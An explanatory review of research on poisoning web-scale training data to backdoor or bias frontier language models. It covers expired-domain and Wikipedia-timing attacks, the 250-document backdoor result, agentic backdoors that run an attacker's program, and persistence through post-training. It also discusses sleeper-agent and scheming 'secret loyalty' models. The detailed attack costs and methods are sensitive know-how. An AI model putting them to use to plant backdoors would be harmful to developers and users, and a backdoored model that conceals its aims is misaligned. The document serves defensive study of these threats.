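# Is poisoning web-scale training data a practical threat to frontier AI models?

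## What data poisoning is and what an attack on a frontier model would need

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It works on many kinds of AI. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier, which can learn to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if someone tampers with its training pictures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give attackers a new opportunity because developers collect much of the training text from the web, where anyone can publish.

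Frontier models are the most capable AI systems, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They learn from far more text than any company's staff could read. Whether an attacker could exploit that in practice depends on what happens to a web page between its publication and the release of a model trained on it.

### From web page to finished model

No frontier developer fully discloses how it trains its models, so the process is easiest to follow in a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and was released with the data.

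The work starts with crawling, in which programs visit web pages and save copies. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Frontier developers also use Common Crawl and run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists Common Crawl and the company's crawler GPTBot, and puts the total at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and HuggingFace, and the crawler ClaudeBot. Anyone can influence the data at this stage by putting up a page, editing a wiki or commenting under an article. Suppliers can too, because both companies also obtain private datasets from third parties.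 Neither company discloses what share of its training text comes from the open web.

Developers then curate the crawled data by extracting, filtering, deduplicating and sometimes rewriting it. The Olmo 3 team blocked listed spam and adult sites and discarded pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and recurring passages of 500 bytes or more reduced that to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the documents by topic and scored their quality. The team's published sampling example drops the lowest-quality 40 per cent of the data and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. An attacker therefore gains little by pasting one long text across thousands of sites, but might gain a lot from a page that scores well, because training could repeat it.

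Other developers filter their data in much the same way. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also blocks known malicious domains and uses language models to judge quality. But these filters are meant to remove junk, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that they weren't designed to catch sabotage. The large amount of text removed for Olmo 3 also doesn't show how likely an attacker's text is to get through, because much of what was removed was copies, spam and pages in other languages. Employees control filtering directly, while outsiders can only write text that they expect to pass. If a developer has published its filters, outsiders can test their text against them first.

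In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of the curated text. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected code, mathematics and question-answering material ("midtraining"), and finally on a batch of long documents. During these stages, only someone with access to the files, such as an employee, could still change them.

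Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Developers pay people to write some of this material. OpenAI reports using data from vendors and experienced professionals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic train on conversations with users whose settings allow it. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' use of unreleased models. A hostile contractor could therefore conceivably poison post-training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions this route but adds that researchers have studied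 its feasibility less than that of the web route.

Developers then test and release the model. If the public can download it, someone may circulate a tampered copy, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls a supply-chain attack. This can do real harm, but it requires no access to the original training data and is a separate problem from poisoning the web.

### Poisoning, backdoors and what attackers might want

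Data poisoning differs from ordinary bad data because someone does it deliberately. Models can also get worse when they train on too much output from earlier models, which researchers call model collapse, but no adversary causes it.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string or a situation. Souly and colleagues built a harmless one by continuing to train an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets), with some samples that taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. A user who never typed the phrase would notice nothing odd. The researchers tested whether the model switched to German after the phrase, and whether it stayed in English without the phrase or after a similar-looking one.

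The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as a success in its headline results if any of 32 attempts produces the planted action. This is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it gives a higher rate than a single attempt would.

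Some attackers might want to make a model perform worse rather than give it a backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives flipping the labels on training examples as a way to do this. Routine performance tests reveal this kind of damage, so it is the easiest for a developer to notice.

A propagandist or an unscrupulous marketing department would instead want to bias the model's answers towards a particular belief or preference. Graf and colleagues tested this by training small models on planted text that favoured one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine over its rival. This attack uses no trigger, so everyone who asks about the topic gets the biased answer. A developer can find the bias by asking about the right topic, but has to think of the topic first.

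A backdoor is the hardest to find because it leaves normal performance intact. The categories overlap. Souly and colleagues mainly tested backdoors that make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the effect of the backdoor is degradation. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks slightly differently, by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goal, and an earlier edition lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning separately.

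A result about one attack aim may not apply to another. Anthropic, which took part in the gibberish study, cautioned that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or get around a model's safety training.

### A false page in an answer is not a poisoned model

Many chatbots fetch web pages while they answer. This is called retrieval, and it changes the answer but not the trained model. If someone puts up a page with an invented fact and a chatbot repeats it the next day, retrieval is the likely explanation, and the error should go away once the chatbot stops finding the page. An error learned in training appears only in a later model, and it remains after the page is gone. OpenAI says GPTBot stopped collecting data for GPT-6 Astra in about May 2026, and the model went on the EU market in September. A page that first appeared in June could not have entered the training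 data through that crawler, but a chatbot running on the model could still have fetched it.

News reports often fail to distinguish poisoned training data from poisoned documents that a model retrieves when it answers, and so do some specialists. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* uses "data poisoning" for an attack that plants five documents per question in a database from which a model retrieves. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses similar attacks in its section on poisoning, but notes that they need no training. A simple first check to tell the two apart is to ask the model the same question with web access switched off.

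The two can also work together. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data and later puts the trigger on a web page for an agent to read. When the agent retrieves the page, the trigger activates behaviour the model learned in training.

### Four conditions for a practical attack

An attacker who starts from the open web must overcome four obstacles, and failing at any one of them defeats the attack.

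1. The poison gets into the source data. Some page has to accept the text, and a crawler has to save it.
2. It survives curation, in a form that still teaches what the attacker intended.
3. There is enough of it to change the model.
4. The change survives post-training, and the developer's tests do not expose it.

The inclusion probability is the chance that a page the attacker tries to poison ends up in the final training data with the poison in it. Graf and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the chance that a page is open to posting, the chance that the crawled and extracted text contains the post, and the chance that the filters keep it. With an inclusion probability of one in a thousand, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned documents must try to poison about 100,000 pages.

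The amount of poison an attack needs can be measured as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents, or a poison rate, their share of the training data. A thousand poisoned documents among a billion is a rate of 0.0001 per cent. If success depends on the rate, an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows. If it depends on the count, an attacker needs no more documents for a huge model than for a small one, and has more places on the web to put them because the larger model's training data draws on more of it.

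The conditions affect one another, because text that teaches a crude behaviour efficiently may look strange enough for curation to remove it. Graf and colleagues put several kinds of poison through the sort of AI rewriting that some developers apply to crawled pages. Gibberish and repeated instructions no longer worked as poison after the rewriting, but the substance of about two-thirds of the planted claims remained.

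Studies usually test one or two of the conditions and assume the rest. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can already alter a fixed number of training examples, ask how many an attack needs, and state that they demonstrate no end-to-end attack. Hu and colleagues assume that the poison enters the pretraining data and ask whether its effect lasts through clean post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that earlier researchers attacked each stage of post-training separately. Graf and colleagues test the most conditions, estimating inclusion in the training data and also training models on the planted text. But they simulated the posting, and they set the amount of poison in training themselves rather than using whatever passed the filters. It would be a mistake to multiply the success rates from different papers into one overall probability, because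 each team used a different poison, and text that passed one team's test might fail another's.

### Where the disagreement lies

Those who take the threat seriously argue that an attacker needs little money and few documents. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an outsider could alter widely used datasets at little cost, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents sufficed for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. On this view, the attacker needs no inside help, and a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. Sceptics answer that published attacks mostly assume the access they need. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) reviewed these attacks in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* and concluded that the assumption had not been properly justified. They argued that developers keep their data private, clean it thoroughly and supervise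 how post-training data is made, and that an attacker who poisons an early stage has no control over later ones, which may dilute or overwrite the effect. The two sides agree on part of this. Anthropic wrote of the 250-document result that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their material into the training data at all, and that their attacks must also withstand post-training.

He et al. wrote in February 2025, before the experiments by Souly, Graf and Hu. Their main example of dilution was poison that entered during training on example answers and faded during preference training, which is weak evidence about poison from pretraining.

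Secrecy about training data is a limited defence against poisoning. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a university group, examines the training-data summaries that EU law requires. It reports that no provider named the websites it crawls and that most did not say which version of Common Crawl they used. This secrecy hampers an attacker who wants to pick particular pages, but it does far less against the kind Graf and colleagues consider, who posts widely and accepts that few of the posts will reach the training data. It also keeps outside researchers from measuring the pipelines that matter most.

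Researchers have to work with substitutes for frontier models and their data pipelines. They can measure how often planted text would reach a training set, but only for a pipeline they can inspect. Graf and colleagues used Olmo 3's filters and warn that the large companies' crawlers and filters may differ. Training experiments can establish cause and effect, because researchers can compare poisoned and clean models. But the largest models trained had 13 billion parameters in Souly and colleagues' experiments and four billion in Hu and colleagues', and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger.

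Tracing a deployed model's behaviour to planted training text, rather than to text it retrieved while answering, could show that poisoning has worked outside the laboratory. The absence of known cases is harder to interpret, because a successful backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Security agencies may know of unpublished incidents, which gives their judgements some independent weight, but those judgements may also rest on the same few papers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review, cites the 250-document result as a reason to doubt that larger datasets dilute the risk.

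## Measurements of who can get poison into training data

Most research on poisoning assumes the poison is already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could put it there. They looked for datasets whose contents an attacker can know in advance, and found that an attacker could exploit expired web domains and scheduled snapshots of Wikipedia.

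### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Maintainers publish many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves, possibly years after the list was made. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse in the meantime, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address, though they can't change the caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things.

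In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 a year to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

An attack like this only reaches people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To see whether people were still downloading such datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error to every image request and logged the visitors. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on the domains they had bought, and those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they counted more than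 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They stored network addresses only in scrambled form, so the count doesn't separate students from large laboratories.

They then checked that controlling the pictures alone was enough to poison a model. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 listed pictures for each of ten target images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset per target, all from domains within a $1,000 budget. They then trained one model on this copy to match images to text, and it gave six of the ten targets the attacker's label. The team also tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as obscene, and succeeded with nine. Each picture was classified only once, so repeated tries didn't inflate these rates. This is good evidence about image models, but weaker evidence about the text that a chatbot learns from.

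The loophole had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used it. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset, they found a domain speculator serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, which the team calls frontrunning. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers train on the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying program goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before the program reaches it. The edit then stays in that published copy permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

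Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English copy of Wikipedia. Their estimates for other languages ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent. They could use public records to predict when an article would be copied, to within about half an hour in most cases, and about a third of reversions took more than an hour. The estimates assume one attempt per article, but the team expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker's success rate lower. At 6.5 per cent, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits during the day or so of copying to poison 250 articles, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Editors would probably notice that many edits, but a few false claims in little-read articles would be much easier to get through.

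### Defences, and who needs them

A simple remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents) for each image, so that downloaders can discard any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted dataset maintainers, six datasets added hashes: LAION-400M, three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and the caption datasets CC3M and CC12M. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets released after the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

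One reason not to reject images that fail a hash check is that doing so can discard most of a dataset. Website owners resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, and each change alters the hash. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include trusted moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying process.

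The reviewers who accepted the paper for a leading security conference complained that the attack exposes no fundamental flaw, because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, calls such attacks "increasingly practical" and concludes that securing web-scale datasets will need to become a priority.

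The evidence that attackers can get poison into training data is strong for public lists of images but weaker for a laboratory that does its own crawling. Split-view poisoning needs a gap between the inspection of a page and its download. A laboratory with its own crawler avoids this gap by saving each page when it visits, then filtering and training on that copy. Common Crawl also stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can still publish poison there, but can't be sure that a crawler will visit or that the new page will pass the filters. The laboratory remains exposed if it downloads images from someone else's list, and frontrunning threatens anyone who trains on Wikipedia's published copies.

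For most of a frontier model's training text, then, the threat depends on how often poison on an ordinary web page gets through crawling and curation. Carlini and colleagues did not study this.

### The odds for a web comment

Graf and colleagues measured those odds for comments under articles and blog posts. Comment sections appear across the web, whereas Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

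The team took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. Working on their own copies, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through Olmo 3's text extraction and filters. The planted text survived extraction 71.9 per cent of the time. Rule-based filters kept 28.8 per cent of the remaining pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5 per cent. The inclusion probability is therefore

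0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Nearly 97 per cent of those pages have no comments to add to, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting.

The real number of attempts could be much higher. In the team's breakdown by platform, only about 23 per cent of comment pages accepted posts from people without an account, and an attacker restricted to those would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The team never posted on a live site, so they couldn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would remove. They also sampled pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so their estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment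 is posted. On the other hand, an attacker who posted only on English-language pages would avoid most of the loss at the language filter.

Also, no one has shown that 190,000 attempts would be enough to plant the backdoor that took 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, and each was surrounded by somebody else's article. The documents in the 250-document study ran to several hundred tokens or more, much of it gibberish, so 250 comments would contain far less poison.

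Advertisements fail as a way to get poison into training data, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page. The little advertising text they could extract was leaked code or filler from Google, none of it written by an advertiser.

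Some opponents of AI have already served hostile text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three tools that website owners use for this. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain serves readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. The study found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl. It also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, so at least one hostile page got through a real curation process. A single page of nonsense is harmless in a dataset that size, and the study didn't test whether any of this material changed a model.

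### The sceptics' case from curation

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that an attacker who posts poisoned text on the web can't control whether it survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it then has the intended effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report that takes poisoning seriously, calls the web route "spray and pray" for these reasons. The objections of He and colleagues about private, well-cleaned data support the same point.

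Together, these obstacles are serious. Besides deduplication and rewriting, the attacker has to get past filters, and can't rehearse the attack because the filters are secret. The only real test is to wait months for the next model and try the trigger. If the trigger doesn't work, the attacker doesn't learn which stage failed.

Deduplication made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, presumably because it compared whole documents, and the same comment under two articles leaves two different documents. Olmo 3 also removes repeated passages in a separate step, but that step would probably miss the comment too, since a 37.5-word comment is well below the 500-byte minimum.

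In their test, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70 per cent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent, and other triggers survived no more often. Rewriting crawled text is therefore a fair defence against backdoors with artificial triggers but a poor one against propaganda.

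The team had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had passed the filters, but this didn't significantly raise their survival rate. Pages with natural comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2 per cent against 5.5. The likely reason is that the filters score each page as a whole, so the result depends mostly on the article above the comment. An attacker who can't see the filters is therefore probably at little disadvantage, as long as the private filters work in the same way.

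Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in code filters. They put Poison Fountain's code through the open curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, and 93.6 per cent of it passed, against 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Human annotators found errors in two-thirds of a sample of the poisoned code. For one tarpit's text, a trivial change of punctuation raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent. These filters judge a document by its appearance and don't check whether its content is correct. Having a language model check this is also difficult, since the six that the researchers tried agreed only weakly to moderately with the human annotators about which documents had errors. However, StarCoder2 learns from code repositories, so someone would have to upload the poisoned code there first.

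These measurements don't show what happens in a private pipeline. Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline, and they recommend that developers treat comments separately from the main text or strip them out. A frontier laboratory may already strip them without outsiders knowing, in which case the probability of inclusion by this route is close to zero. If it uses lighter filters than Olmo 3's, the probability is higher than 0.13 per cent.

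A private filter aimed at poison would also have to be very good. Banerjee and Aarne consider one that catches 99.9 per cent of it. The attacker would then need 250,000 documents instead of 250, which they point out is still less than a thousandth of one per cent of a very large training set. Poison that rare would be hard to find by sampling, but the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many documents. If such a filter came on top of the losses that Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would need 6.5 million comments instead of 6,500. A state could run a campaign of that size, but it would be difficult to hide.

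### Suppliers, contractors and insiders

Strangers can publish or alter the public datasets of example answers that some developers use for post-training. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as safe because it is "usually privately curated", but that reason does not apply to these datasets. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A company that builds an agent from downloaded datasets and checkpoints is more exposed to this than a laboratory that makes its own.

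Users are another possible source of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that if a developer trains on ratings of its chatbot's replies, a group could repeatedly prompt the chatbot for slanted answers and rate them highly. They don't report a case of this working.

Contractors and data vendors can get poison into training data much more easily than someone posting comments, because the developer has asked for their text and intends to train on it. Banerjee and Aarne want laboratories to examine purchased data with extra care, and note that vendors still need a credible way to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

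Employees may have the best access, since they can read the filters or weaken them. An intruder who stole the filtering code could test poisoned data against it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies may underestimate this danger. They think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than public web data, which companies know strangers try to poison. Hu and colleagues find private curation reassuring, but Banerjee and Aarne worry that it brings fewer checks as well as fewer outsiders. They offer no survey of companies' practices, so this is an informed guess, but a reasonable one, since a company has less reason to suspect data it commissioned.

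Closer inspection might not catch the poison either. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They rate insider attacks as only moderately likely, partly because the culprit risks prosecution. But they consider states the most likely attackers, and a state can recruit an employee. They also worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

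The way an attacker gets poison into training data may limit what they can plant. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne discuss a sophisticated kind, in which the model schemes for its master across many situations without needing a trigger. They regard this as the gravest long-term threat because such a model could conceal its aims during testing. They think it is unclear whether web poisoning could produce one, since that may require more precise changes to behaviour than scattered text can make. Someone who controls post-training data has a better chance of making them.

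That is somewhat reassuring about the open web, but it may not stay so for long. Banerjee and Aarne also hold that a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same poisoning method may produce both. If they are right, poison that causes a crude bias in one model could cause scheming in a later, more capable one. When they wrote, they judged that models couldn't yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might be able to in the near future.

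## Training experiments on how much poison is needed and whether it lasts

An attacker whose text reaches the training set still needs enough of it to change the model, and the change has to last until release. Researchers used to measure the amount needed as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used a share of 0.1 per cent, which would be ten billion tokens for a model trained on ten trillion. Hardly anyone could get that much poison onto the web and through the filters, so if attackers really needed a fixed share, the size of the training set alone would protect frontier models.

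### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all at the two smaller sizes, got half or double that. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

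The researchers scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The same number probably worked at every size because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

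For the backdoor that switches a model from English to German, the team varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far. They then fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

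This is strong evidence against dilution as a defence, but only for simple behaviours. Making a model produce gibberish was the most potent of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues had tried. Souly and colleagues also measured this attack straight after pretraining, before the models were trained to be assistants, so they don't claim to have shown an end-to-end attack.

### A more useful backdoor takes far more

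Hu and colleagues tried to use poisoned training data to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into a command-line agent.

The team compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command. The other stated in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that a certain situation calls for the command. The prose worked far better, with a success rate of 92.7 per cent in the largest model, against 3.2 per cent for the imitated conversations. The team suggests that training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but never corrects a false claim. The prose also looks more like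 normal text, which makes it harder to filter out.

They also compared two triggers, a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it and a kind of ordinary file path that can turn up in a user's own request. The table gives the prose poison's attack success rate after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary path, within 32 tries | Ordinary path, one try | Rare string, within 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
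|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Without the trigger, the post-trained models produced the command in less than 0.1 per cent of samples, and they did as well as clean models on capability tests.

But 0.1 per cent of this training set is about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion probability for web comments, getting that many in would take some 13 million comments. With 250 documents, success was 0.0 per cent in all five configurations that the team tested, even within 32 tries. With 2,500 it was at most 1.4 per cent within 32 tries on the main test, and 0.07 per cent on a single try. (On a second test, which put the rare string elsewhere in the prompt, the 32-try figure was 1.7 per cent.)

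Comparing only the number of documents exaggerates the contrast with the gibberish study. Hu and colleagues' documents average about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 250 of Hu and colleagues' documents contain only about an eighth as much text. A fairer comparison uses 2,500 of their documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more poison than Souly and colleagues needed, yet Hu and colleagues' attack still almost always failed.

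It isn't clear why. The models may never have learned the behaviour from so little text, or clean post-training may have erased it. It is hard to tell which from the experiment, because the team tested the models in a chat format that a model straight out of pretraining doesn't yet know. The 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-path trigger was by far the most vulnerable combination, but the team tested it with 250 documents and with about 500,000, and nothing in between, so the number an attacker would need could be anywhere in that range.

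### Does scale help the attacker?

Success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But every model in those runs was trained on the same amount of text. The team also ran a few cheaper experiments in which the training set grew with the model. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate within 32 tries was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. These results don't show that larger models are easier targets when their training data grows too, though each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be mostly noise.

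Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested a wider range of sizes by fine-tuning 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful compliance and political bias faster from the same poisoned data. The trend for a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and larger versions of one model family, Gemma 2, seemed more resistant. The lowest non-zero poison rate tested was 0.5 per cent, thousands of times higher than in the 250-document result. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that larger models are also more sensitive to a cruder kind of harm, the loss of general quality when someone corrupts part of the pretraining data.

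Graf and colleagues found instead that post-training removed more of the poison's effect from the largest models than from the smallest. They planted brand preferences in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at poison rates of up to 0.1 per cent, and measured how often a model gave the favoured brand the higher probability. Before post-training, the highest rate shifted this figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Post-training on clean example answers cut the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, which kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The two largest models kept less than 15 per cent.

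One possible reason is that the planted behaviours differ. A rare association between a trigger and a command hardly comes up in clean post-training, so post-training doesn't correct it, and a larger model may remember it better. Recommending one brand over another is part of ordinary conversation, which post-training reshapes, and larger models may also learn more from post-training. But this can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of preferences, including the three pairs that Graf and colleagues reused, and found that a bias survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, which may matter as much as model size.

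All of these pretraining experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Souly and colleagues' largest run took about 2 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion × 260 billion). Training a model of the same size on ten trillion tokens would take nearly 40 times as many, and frontier models are also much larger, so the gap in compute is probably a factor of hundreds or more. In ten trillion tokens, the 250 gibberish documents would make up about four millionths of one per cent. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold range of data, which gives good reason to expect that it won't rise in proportion to the data beyond that range, but nobody has published a test at such a low rate.

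### What survives post-training

Hubinger and colleagues made the persistence of backdoors a prominent worry with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the following year. The backdoor persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. However, they planted it after pretraining with a large amount of malicious data, which an attacker who can only post content on the web could not do.

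Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean example answers and preferences. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, three of their four attacks survived the clean training: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring chosen products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not survive. It still changed the models' replies, but often made them incoherent, and the researchers think their models may have been too weak to learn it properly.

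The gibberish backdoor clearly survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts. Hu and colleagues cite both Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as showing that pretraining poison survives post-training, but only Zhang and colleagues tested this.

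Experiments from 2026 also covered agents and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor lost almost none of its effectiveness. Its success rate within 32 tries was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

Other backdoors were much less persistent. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding agents that uploaded a user's credentials in every test containing the trigger. Training on clean example tasks cut the backdoor's success rate on a single try to between 7 and 20 per cent, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged, presumably because the trigger never came up in training, so the model was never penalised for reacting to it. The team also found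 a way to help a backdoor survive later training, which raised one model's final success rate from 20 to 76 per cent. This method requires control of the model itself, so it threatens companies that build on someone else's model but can't be carried out by poisoning web data.

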